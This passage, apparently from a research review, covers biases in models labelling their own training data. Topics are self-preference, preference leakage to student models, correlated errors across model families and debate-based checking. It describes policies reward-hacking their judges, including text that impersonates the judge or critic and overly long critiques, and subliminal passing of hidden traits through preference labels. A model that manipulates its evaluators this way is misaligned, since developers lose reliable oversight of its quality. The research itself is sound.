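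Other studies also find that the remaining bias is usually small and depends on the model:

- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 responses to control for quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses by around 0.02, on a scale where most scores were between 0.9 and 1. Two older Claude models had almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.
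- Awuni and colleagues found a family effect of between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. A simpler calculation, which didn't account for quality, had suggested 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. After the correction, both were at 7.6.
- When Chae and colleagues hid the authors of the story selections, self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale. This estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost every selection similar scores. The selections contained no writing by the models, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for a familiar style.
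- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Llama models showed no strong bias. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

A few points of bias can change which of two similar models wins a benchmark, but whether they change what a policy learns depends on which responses the labeller compares.

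### Favouring a model's students

A model can also favour text from another model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* measured this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers to produce three student models, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The three teacher models then judged pairs of students.

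Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_{ij}=(W_{ii}+W_{ij})/2$ be the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The *preference leakage score* is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The table shows averages over two benchmarks.

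| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |

A score near zero means only that the two judges agree about the students. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favour the same style, both could overrate students that write in it, and the score wouldn't show this.

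For the first pair of teachers and Mistral-7B students, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the writer of the training answers. It was 19.3% for an inherited writer, 8.9% for models in the same series and 2.8% for models from different series in one family. The score for an inherited writer was 22.3% when it answered different prompts from those used in its own training. The judges in the 2.8% case, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker, so some of the drop may reflect noisier judging rather than a more distant relationship.

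The judges were poor at recognising their students' responses, with accuracy mostly around chance (30% to 53%). The students did have distinct styles, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students' responses apart was right 82% of the time. The judges' poor recognition also fits the familiarity explanation better than the recognition one.

These scores measure how judges evaluate finished students, not what a policy learns from preference labels. In the main experiment, the students learned only by imitating the teachers' answers.

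In one variation, GPT-4o and Gemini compared pairs of responses, and the researchers used DPO to train a student on each model's labels. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the same two models. Labels seem to pass on much less of a model's taste than demonstrations do, at least in this experiment.

### When the bias can affect training

In ordinary self-labelling, the policy writes both responses. Suppose the labeller adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to any text from its own model. Both responses receive the bonus, so it cancels:

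$$\big(Q(y_1)+0.5\big)-\big(Q(y_2)+0.5\big)=Q(y_1)-Q(y_2).$$

The bias does not change the labels. The bonus also cancels in reinforcement learning with direct scores if the training compares only the policy's own responses to the same prompt.

The bonus doesn't cancel if one response comes from another model. Suppose the labeller's own response is worse by 0.3. With the bonus, it scores 0.2 higher, and the labeller prefers it 55% of the time instead of 43%. If the developer averages the probabilities and keeps only the winner, the label is wrong. The bonus also makes the labeller's own weak responses more likely to pass if the developer keeps every response that scores above a fixed threshold.

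Self-preference can bias a labeller whenever its own model wrote one of the responses, even if that model is not the one being trained. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with responses that GPT-4 had written. Any self-preference would have made GPT-4's text win more often and pushed the policy to imitate it. If the policy had been the labeller, the same bias would have favoured its own weaker responses and made it harder to learn from GPT-4's better ones. A developer who wants to mix responses from several models therefore has a reason to choose a labeller that wrote none of them.

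Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* how strongly a policy can pick up a consistent bias. They added a signature to each response in a preference dataset and simulated annotators who favoured certain kinds of name. Between two equally good responses, the annotators would choose the favoured kind roughly 70% of the time. The policy used both kinds equally often before DPO, and used the favoured kind 96% of the time afterwards.

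Ferrara and colleagues correct for this by adding a separate bias term to the DPO loss. The term is zero when both responses have the attribute or neither does, as in the cancellation above. When only one has it, the policy learns less from a label that agrees with the labeller's bias and more from one that goes against it. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But the developer has to decide whether an attribute makes a response better or the labeller is merely biased towards it, because labels alone can't show this. They tested names, length and formatting but not authorship, although a developer usually knows which model wrote each response and could treat authorship as the attribute.

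A separate reward model can also pick up such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested one isolated surface feature at a time and found that preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. It traced part of the problem to patterns in the models' training data.

### Why a taste for familiar wording doesn't cancel

Two responses from the same policy can differ in how predictable they are. If the labeller gives a larger bonus to the more predictable one, the bonuses don't cancel.

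Suppose the labeller is a frozen copy of the policy and its bonus is $\lambda\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of its taste for probable text. Adding this to the true quality in the solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{Q(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the same sharpening effect, acting on style as well as correctness. Suppose the policy has two equally good ways of opening an email and uses them 60% and 40% of the time. If $\lambda=\beta$, training changes the split to 69% and 31%. If the trained policy then becomes both the labeller and the reference for another round, the split becomes 84% and 16%, so the policy loses variety without writing better openings.

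It's less clear how much this happens in practice. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. Training made the stories more predictable to an outside model. Compared with stories from the base model of the same family, those from the trained versions were about 24% to 25% less surprising per token for Zephyr and 7% to 9% less for OLMo-2. Almost all of this change came from training the models to imitate demonstrations, before any training on preference labels.

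When the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable one had grown by as much as one percentage point, according to the best estimates. Growth of up to about 5 points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most in predictability. This is some evidence against a feedback loop in which a policy writes more predictably and also rewards predictability more as a labeller. However, the experiment covered only ten story prompts and didn't include self-labelling. Even a constant preference for predictable text could narrow the policy's style if training continued for long enough.

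Changing the labeller would solve only part of the problem. Training made largely the same stories more familiar to both families' models, with correlations of 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. Nik Khah and Bahreini attribute this to a style that chatbots share. An outside labeller may therefore favour much of the wording that the policy's own model would favour.

Human labels may have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research which found that people tend to favour text to which base models assign high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that reproduced their preferences perfectly would still score conventional answers higher.

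Cancellation applies only to a bonus for authorship. It doesn't correct factual mistakes that the labeller and the policy share, or prevent labels from passing on traits that aren't visible in the text.

### Why the evaluator should be separate

A policy trained on a labeller's preferences learns that labeller's tastes as well as what makes a response better. If the same model then evaluates the policy, both raise the score. Suppose training improves the true quality of the policy's responses by 0.3, and matching the labeller's tastes adds another 0.5 to the labeller's score. The labeller will prefer the new responses to the old ones 69% of the time, but an evaluator without those tastes will prefer them only 57% of the time.

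A fixed bonus for authorship would cancel when the evaluator compares the policy with its own starting version, since both texts come from the same model, but not when it compares the policy with another company's model. The tastes the policy has learned increase its score in both comparisons.

An evaluator can have a weaker form of this problem if it is related to the labeller or to the model that wrote the policy's demonstrations. *Preference Leakage* gives a real example from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher there than on a leaderboard based on human votes. This gap is small, covers only three models, and could be due to other differences between the two leaderboards.

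Developers can reduce the distortion in several ways, including mixing the sources of the policy's demonstrations. *Preference Leakage* found that replacing some of a teacher's answers with answers from humans or other models reduced the bias roughly in proportion to the share replaced. It found no threshold for the teacher's share below which the bias disappeared.

Rewording the responses before evaluation can also help, because it removes some of the style that is familiar to the judge. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in the same style, the excess win rate that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave itself fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In *Preference Leakage*, removing stylistic features lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the score for Llama and Gemini only from 18.8% to 14.6%. In a separate test on pairs that people had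 labelled, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students, but adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set of examples cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

A developer who has some human ratings can estimate an evaluator's self-preference and subtract it from the scores. Without such ratings, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Even a balanced panel can only average out biases that differ between its members, and all of them may favour the usual chatbot style.

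Human evaluation is the best way to check whether a policy has learned more than its labeller's preferences. In the dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, people judged the self-labelled policy, so the labeller's preference for its own text could not have inflated the policy's 66% win rate.

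## Whether a labeller from another family catches what self-labelling misses

A labeller that shares the policy's mistakes can still approve wrong answers, even if its preference for its own model's text cancels out. The argument for an outside labeller is that it makes different mistakes. Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly and a labeller accepts 90% of its right answers. If the labeller also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it shares most of the policy's mistakes and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the figure falls to 63%, barely above the 60% without a labeller. A labeller with different weights therefore helps only if it has a lower false-positive rate on this particular policy's mistakes.

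### Checking its own answers and other models'

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the argument on 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, then checked their own and each other's solutions. The researchers measured *verifier gain*, which is essentially the generation-verification gap for a judge that accepts or rejects each solution. In the example above, the two labellers have gains of 22 and 3 percentage points.

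Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked solutions from their own family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. The pattern was clearest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families tested, which gained almost nothing from checking their own work. More accurate models wrongly accepted more solutions from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Training the Qwen models to reason similarly made them worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those of other models.

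Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from a second check because they already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. They also found that models accepted more wrong solutions when these were similar in content to their own, even when the solutions came from a model in another family.

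Part of the difference probably comes from how strong the solvers are. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver's solutions, but many solvers in other families are weaker and make more mistakes, which are also easier to catch. Some of the advantage of checking across families would therefore appear even if relatedness had no effect.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's review of its own work with a review by another model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then looked for the errors. Neither model was significantly better in a single review, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus.

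This apparent benefit of using different models may only mean that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A smaller outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus. The planted errors also aren't necessarily ones that Opus would make, so the experiment can't measure how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

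Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

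Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' mistakes about 5 points more often. Two leading models from rival companies can therefore share more mistakes than two mediocre models from the same company, so a developer's name seems an unreliable guide to how different a labeller is. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

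Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy, because two accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$ of a question. Their observed agreement is

$$c_{\mathrm{obs}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)\Big].$$

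If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, two independent models would agree at the rate

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

The similarity is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

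If both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 and each question has four options, chance agreement is 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, the similarity is 0.28.

Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Excluding a model's own answers from its judging is not enough to remove this bias.

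Goel and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from a dissimilar labeller. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had already been trained for each task. The labels were answers rather than preferences. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%.

The gain was larger when the two models were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy between the models. Much of the apparent benefit of a different labeller therefore came from its greater accuracy, though dissimilarity still had a modest effect.

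The advantage of using a labeller from another family may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, even when comparing only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

### A policy that learns to convince its judge

Training can make shared mistakes a much bigger problem, because the policy learns to produce whatever mistakes the labeller accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and judged them without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it towards the answers it accepted and away from those it rejected. This happened twice. The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low.

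On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that used the correct answers for the labels, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate barely changed, so DPO itself did not cause the growing overestimate.

The pass rate can be split into two parts. As before, let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $e$ its false-positive rate. The pass rate is

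$$p=a\,t+(1-a)\,e,$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives the judge's overestimate:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,e-a\,(1-t).$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, which gives the pass rate of 72%. Only a fifth of the answers were right, and the judge already accepted nearly all of those, so the pass rate could rise substantially only if the false-positive rate rose. The false-positive rate rose to 91% even in the run with the smallest effect.

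Since $e$ can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, we also have

$$p-a\le 1-a.$$

When the policy is 20% accurate, the judge can overestimate its accuracy by at most 80 points, and it overestimated by 74. This bound holds for any judge because no pass rate can exceed 100%, although *More Convincing, Not More Correct* calls it falsifiable. The bound is more useful for showing that large overestimates are a risk mainly when the policy is often wrong.

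The gaps were smaller in less restricted settings. When the model reasoned before answering a related set of arithmetic problems, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and its judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

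Still, a policy can have low accuracy simply because its task is hard. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote programs with its normal reasoning, 30% of them worked, and the gap was 28 points before any training against the judge. The main results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the problem is for leading models.

A policy may learn to give bad answers that its own model accepts, and an outside judge might reject them. The table shows how several judges rated the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers in the run with the smallest effect. The panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all did.

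| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Three-family panel | 44% | 55% | 64% |

After training, all the outside judges accepted more of the policy's wrong answers, even though it had never trained against any of them. Llama could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (last column), and it seems the most resistant because it was strict with both. The same is true of the panel. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the policy's own family, separated right answers from wrong ones best.

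With Llama as the labeller during training, the final gap was 40 points, compared with 61 for self-labelling on the same 128 test problems. Some of that reduction may come from Llama's general strictness, and a 40-point overestimate is still a serious failure.

### Why a panel adds fewer opinions than judges

A panel works well if its members make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far that is true of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

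$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94%. On a second dataset, the best judge clearly beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. A panel can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out takes reliable labels.

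The correct answers in this test were the majority choices of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli found a similar number of effective votes, 2.0, on a task where the judges chose the better of two responses.

A panel becomes even less reliable when a policy is trained against it. When the arithmetic policy in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* was trained to satisfy judges from all three families at once, the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had apparently learned to convince judges in general, rather than to exploit the weaknesses of one model.

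*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a less strict panel. The reward was the average verdict of the policy and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. It rose more smoothly than the reward from self-labelling, but accuracy still fell after an initial improvement, while the reward kept rising.

These results have a common explanation. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, a more plausible wrong answer will win more votes. No way of counting the votes can fix that, as long as extra votes never count against an answer.

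### A related judge can be harder to fool

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) directly compares judges from different families. The policies were small Qwen2.5 models, trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The judges stayed frozen and didn't see the correct answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers, which makes the judges' false-positive rates comparable. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy on new problems was 33% before training.

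| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the one from the policy's own family was the hardest to fool. It was also the most accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began, so the result doesn't show that relatedness helps, though relatedness can't have been much of a handicap. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge that Wang tested, judges that were more accurate before training tended to be exploited less (a correlation of −0.69), and within every family the larger judge was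 harder to fool.

Even the best judge made elementary mistakes. It accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. No judge's labels clearly improved either policy's accuracy. Training on the correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so better labels could have improved it. The smaller policy didn't clearly benefit even from the correct answers.

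A labeller's strength also mattered more than its independence when the tasks had no single right answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions about medicine and science. The labeller, which checked each answer against a list of criteria, was either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI and unrelated to the policy. The researchers then calculated how often GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all disagreed with the labeller about the criteria it judged the policy to have newly met.

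With GPT-4o-mini as labeller, the panel rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, it rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker labeller, started getting worse after step 200, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. The panel is more likely to work here than in the earlier uses because the policy never trained against it.

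The weaker labeller gave about seven times as many undeserved credits, but both labellers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied content as stated, or credited material on a related topic. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in checking criteria, but it could also be a tendency shared by models from one developer.

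Using a stronger labeller didn't fix the flaws in the criteria. Judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges asked only about overall quality preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A labeller from another family, given the same list, would probably have rewarded the same change.

Having the judge reason before its verdict may help, even without changing its model family. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small Qwen3 judges that had learned to reason with ones that hadn't. Reward hacking was less severe with the reasoning judges, but a stronger model's ratings of the policies still fell as training continued.

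### Making the labeller answer first

The most effective remedy in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* doesn't change the labeller's weights. An ordinary judge reads the policy's answer and decides whether it looks right. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself first didn't help much, since it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The remedy required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and let it accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% on the 128 test problems, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer in the prompt.

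There is a simple reason why this should work. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It must therefore be wrong itself, so

$$e\le 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, so an independent check should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The 71.9% shows that the judge told to work out the problem for itself was still being swayed by the answer in front of it.

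A Llama judge's false-positive rate also fell, to 3.5%, when it had to answer first. When the researchers used the labeller's own blind solutions to label the training data, the labeller accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy didn't become more accurate. The method also closely resembles majority voting, which can work for hundreds of steps before it collapses, and these runs had only two rounds of training.

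The result depends heavily on the policy having to answer without reasoning. This restriction meant it was right only 20% of the time, while the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge. The labeller was therefore far more capable than the policy, even though both started from the same weights. If both could reason equally well, the policy's remaining mistakes would tend to be on questions that are also hard for the labeller. A labeller might solve 90% of all questions but only 30% of those the policy got wrong, and the ceiling on its false-positive rate would then be 70%.

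The programming experiment shows this limit. Each judge chose from 16 programs that Qwen3-1.7B had written for each problem. The gap is how often the judge approved the programs it chose, minus how often those programs worked. Answering first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 to 23 points. For Qwen3-1.7B judging its own programs, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of the answers it gave before judging were wrong.

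### Giving the judge an opponent's case

Debate training changes the evidence the judge receives. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a policy based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one role the policy solved a difficult mathematics problem, and in the other it argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both sides, and its verdict rewarded one role at the expense of the other.

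Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the policy learned to manipulate the judge. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability may matter more than the 2 extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

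The solver and critic shared weights throughout, so the benefit came from their opposing goals, not from a second model's knowledge. In preliminary tests, a critic that was frozen while the solver trained worked no better than no critic. But a critic that shares the solver's weights can still mislead the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's bias towards length. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic also made up quotations and claimed errors that didn't exist.

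Kenton and colleagues didn't test a judge from another family. They also used problems with definite answers, and a sound critique may be much harder for a judge to distinguish from a merely persuasive one on questions of taste.

Another approach is to look for likely failures before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a flaw in a judge matters only if the policy produces responses that exploit it. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad response by how often the judge accepts it. In the 12 of their main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the kind with the highest product was always the first to spread, while the kind the judge accepted most often was first in only six.

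The researchers planted these responses in a small policy's training data because the policy almost never produced them naturally, so the method still needs testing on behaviour that isn't planted. But the result helps explain why replacing a related judge with an unrelated one can improve or worsen training. The new judge has its own flaws, and the policy may exploit them more often than it exploited the old judge's. A developer can check by having each candidate judge grade the policy's actual responses to questions with known answers.

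### Independent weights or independent judgement

The arithmetic experiments showed that the same plausible answer can still sway a judge with different weights. Even a judge with the policy's original weights can reject that answer if it has worked out its own first. On such problems, catching the error depends mostly on independent judgement, which doesn't require different weights and isn't guaranteed by them.

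Using a labeller with different weights matters more when the policy's own answer is wrong. Suppose the policy has made a mistake after careful reasoning, and a copy of it would repeat that mistake 70% of the time. In those cases the copy would accept the mistake even if it answered the question itself before judging. Suppose also that an unrelated model of similar ability is wrong on half of these questions and, when wrong, gives the same wrong answer as the policy 60% of the time. It would accept only 30% of the policy's mistakes. The unrelated model would have this advantage without being more capable, but the advantage would shrink if the two models' errors became more alike. A labeller with the correct answer in its prompt would do better than either.

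Answering first also works only when the labeller's answer can be matched against the responses, which isn't possible for most preference labels. Before reading the responses, the labeller could instead commit to criteria, or to tests that a program must pass. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* leaves these ideas to future work. For open-ended responses, we therefore don't know how much of an outside labeller's advantage a related labeller could gain by judging more independently.

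## How a related labeller can pass hidden traits to the policy

A labeller can change a policy's preferences even when the responses it judges are unrelated to those preferences. In two experiments from 2026, policies wrote meaningless lists, a labeller instructed to love a particular animal judged them, and some of the policies then showed a slight preference for that animal. The effect seems to depend on the labeller and policy sharing their starting weights, so using a closely related labeller carries this risk however well it judges.

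### Traits in unrelated data

Researchers first saw this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in models that imitate another model's text. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A teacher model with the instruction "You love owls" writes lists of random three-digit numbers, and a student model without the instruction trains on them. The student then becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention owls. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

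A rough explanation is that a network's weights contain accidental links between unrelated things. An instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to produce. When training makes a student with the same weights more likely to produce those numbers, it also tends to make "owl" more probable. A model with different weights has different links, so training it on the same numbers would have different side effects.

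The effect is unreliable even between identical models. Morgulis and Hewitt tried the usual procedure on four small open models, and only Qwen2.5-7B clearly picked up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. But Morgulis and Hewitt also found the effect when they trained all the weights, although they used a stronger method that directly changes the teacher's internal activations.

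### Preference labels on meaningless numbers

A student model that imitates a teacher's number sequences can pick up traces of a trait from every number. A preference label contains much less information because it records only which of two responses won. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels can still pass on a trait. They used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and labeller because earlier work had found stronger effects between models with the same architecture.

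The policy received prompts such as a request to continue the sequence 796, 689, 494, and wrote five continuations of each. The labeller didn't give a verdict in words. The researchers calculated how probable it found each continuation $y$, once with an instruction to love cats and once with a neutral instruction, and subtracted:

$$\Delta s(x,y)=\log p_{\mathrm{cat}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\mathrm{neutral}}(y\mid x).$$

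The continuation with the highest result became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response.

Because of the subtraction, the labels record almost nothing except the effect of the instruction. Suppose continuation A has a log-probability of −60 under the neutral instruction and −59 under the cat instruction, while B has −50 and −50.5. B is far more probable under the cat instruction because it is a more typical list. But that instruction raised A's log-probability by 1 and lowered B's by 0.5, so A is labelled as preferred.

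Magistrali and colleagues used DPO to train one policy on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. They compared both with a control policy trained on labels from the neutral instruction alone. They then asked each policy to choose its favourite of five animals, wording the question 50 different ways. The table shows changes in preference for the labeller's animal, apparently in percentage points.

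| Labeller's animal | Labels as given, against control | Labels reversed, against control | Difference between the two | Difference after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

For cats and lions, the labels moved the policy in the expected direction, and reversing them moved it the other way. Imitating numbers generated by a model that favoured cats raised a student's preference for cats by 6.5 points, so the labels worked about as well as imitation. In the *Preference Leakage* experiments, labels passed on much less of a model's preferences than imitation did, but nobody had filtered those labels to isolate those preferences.

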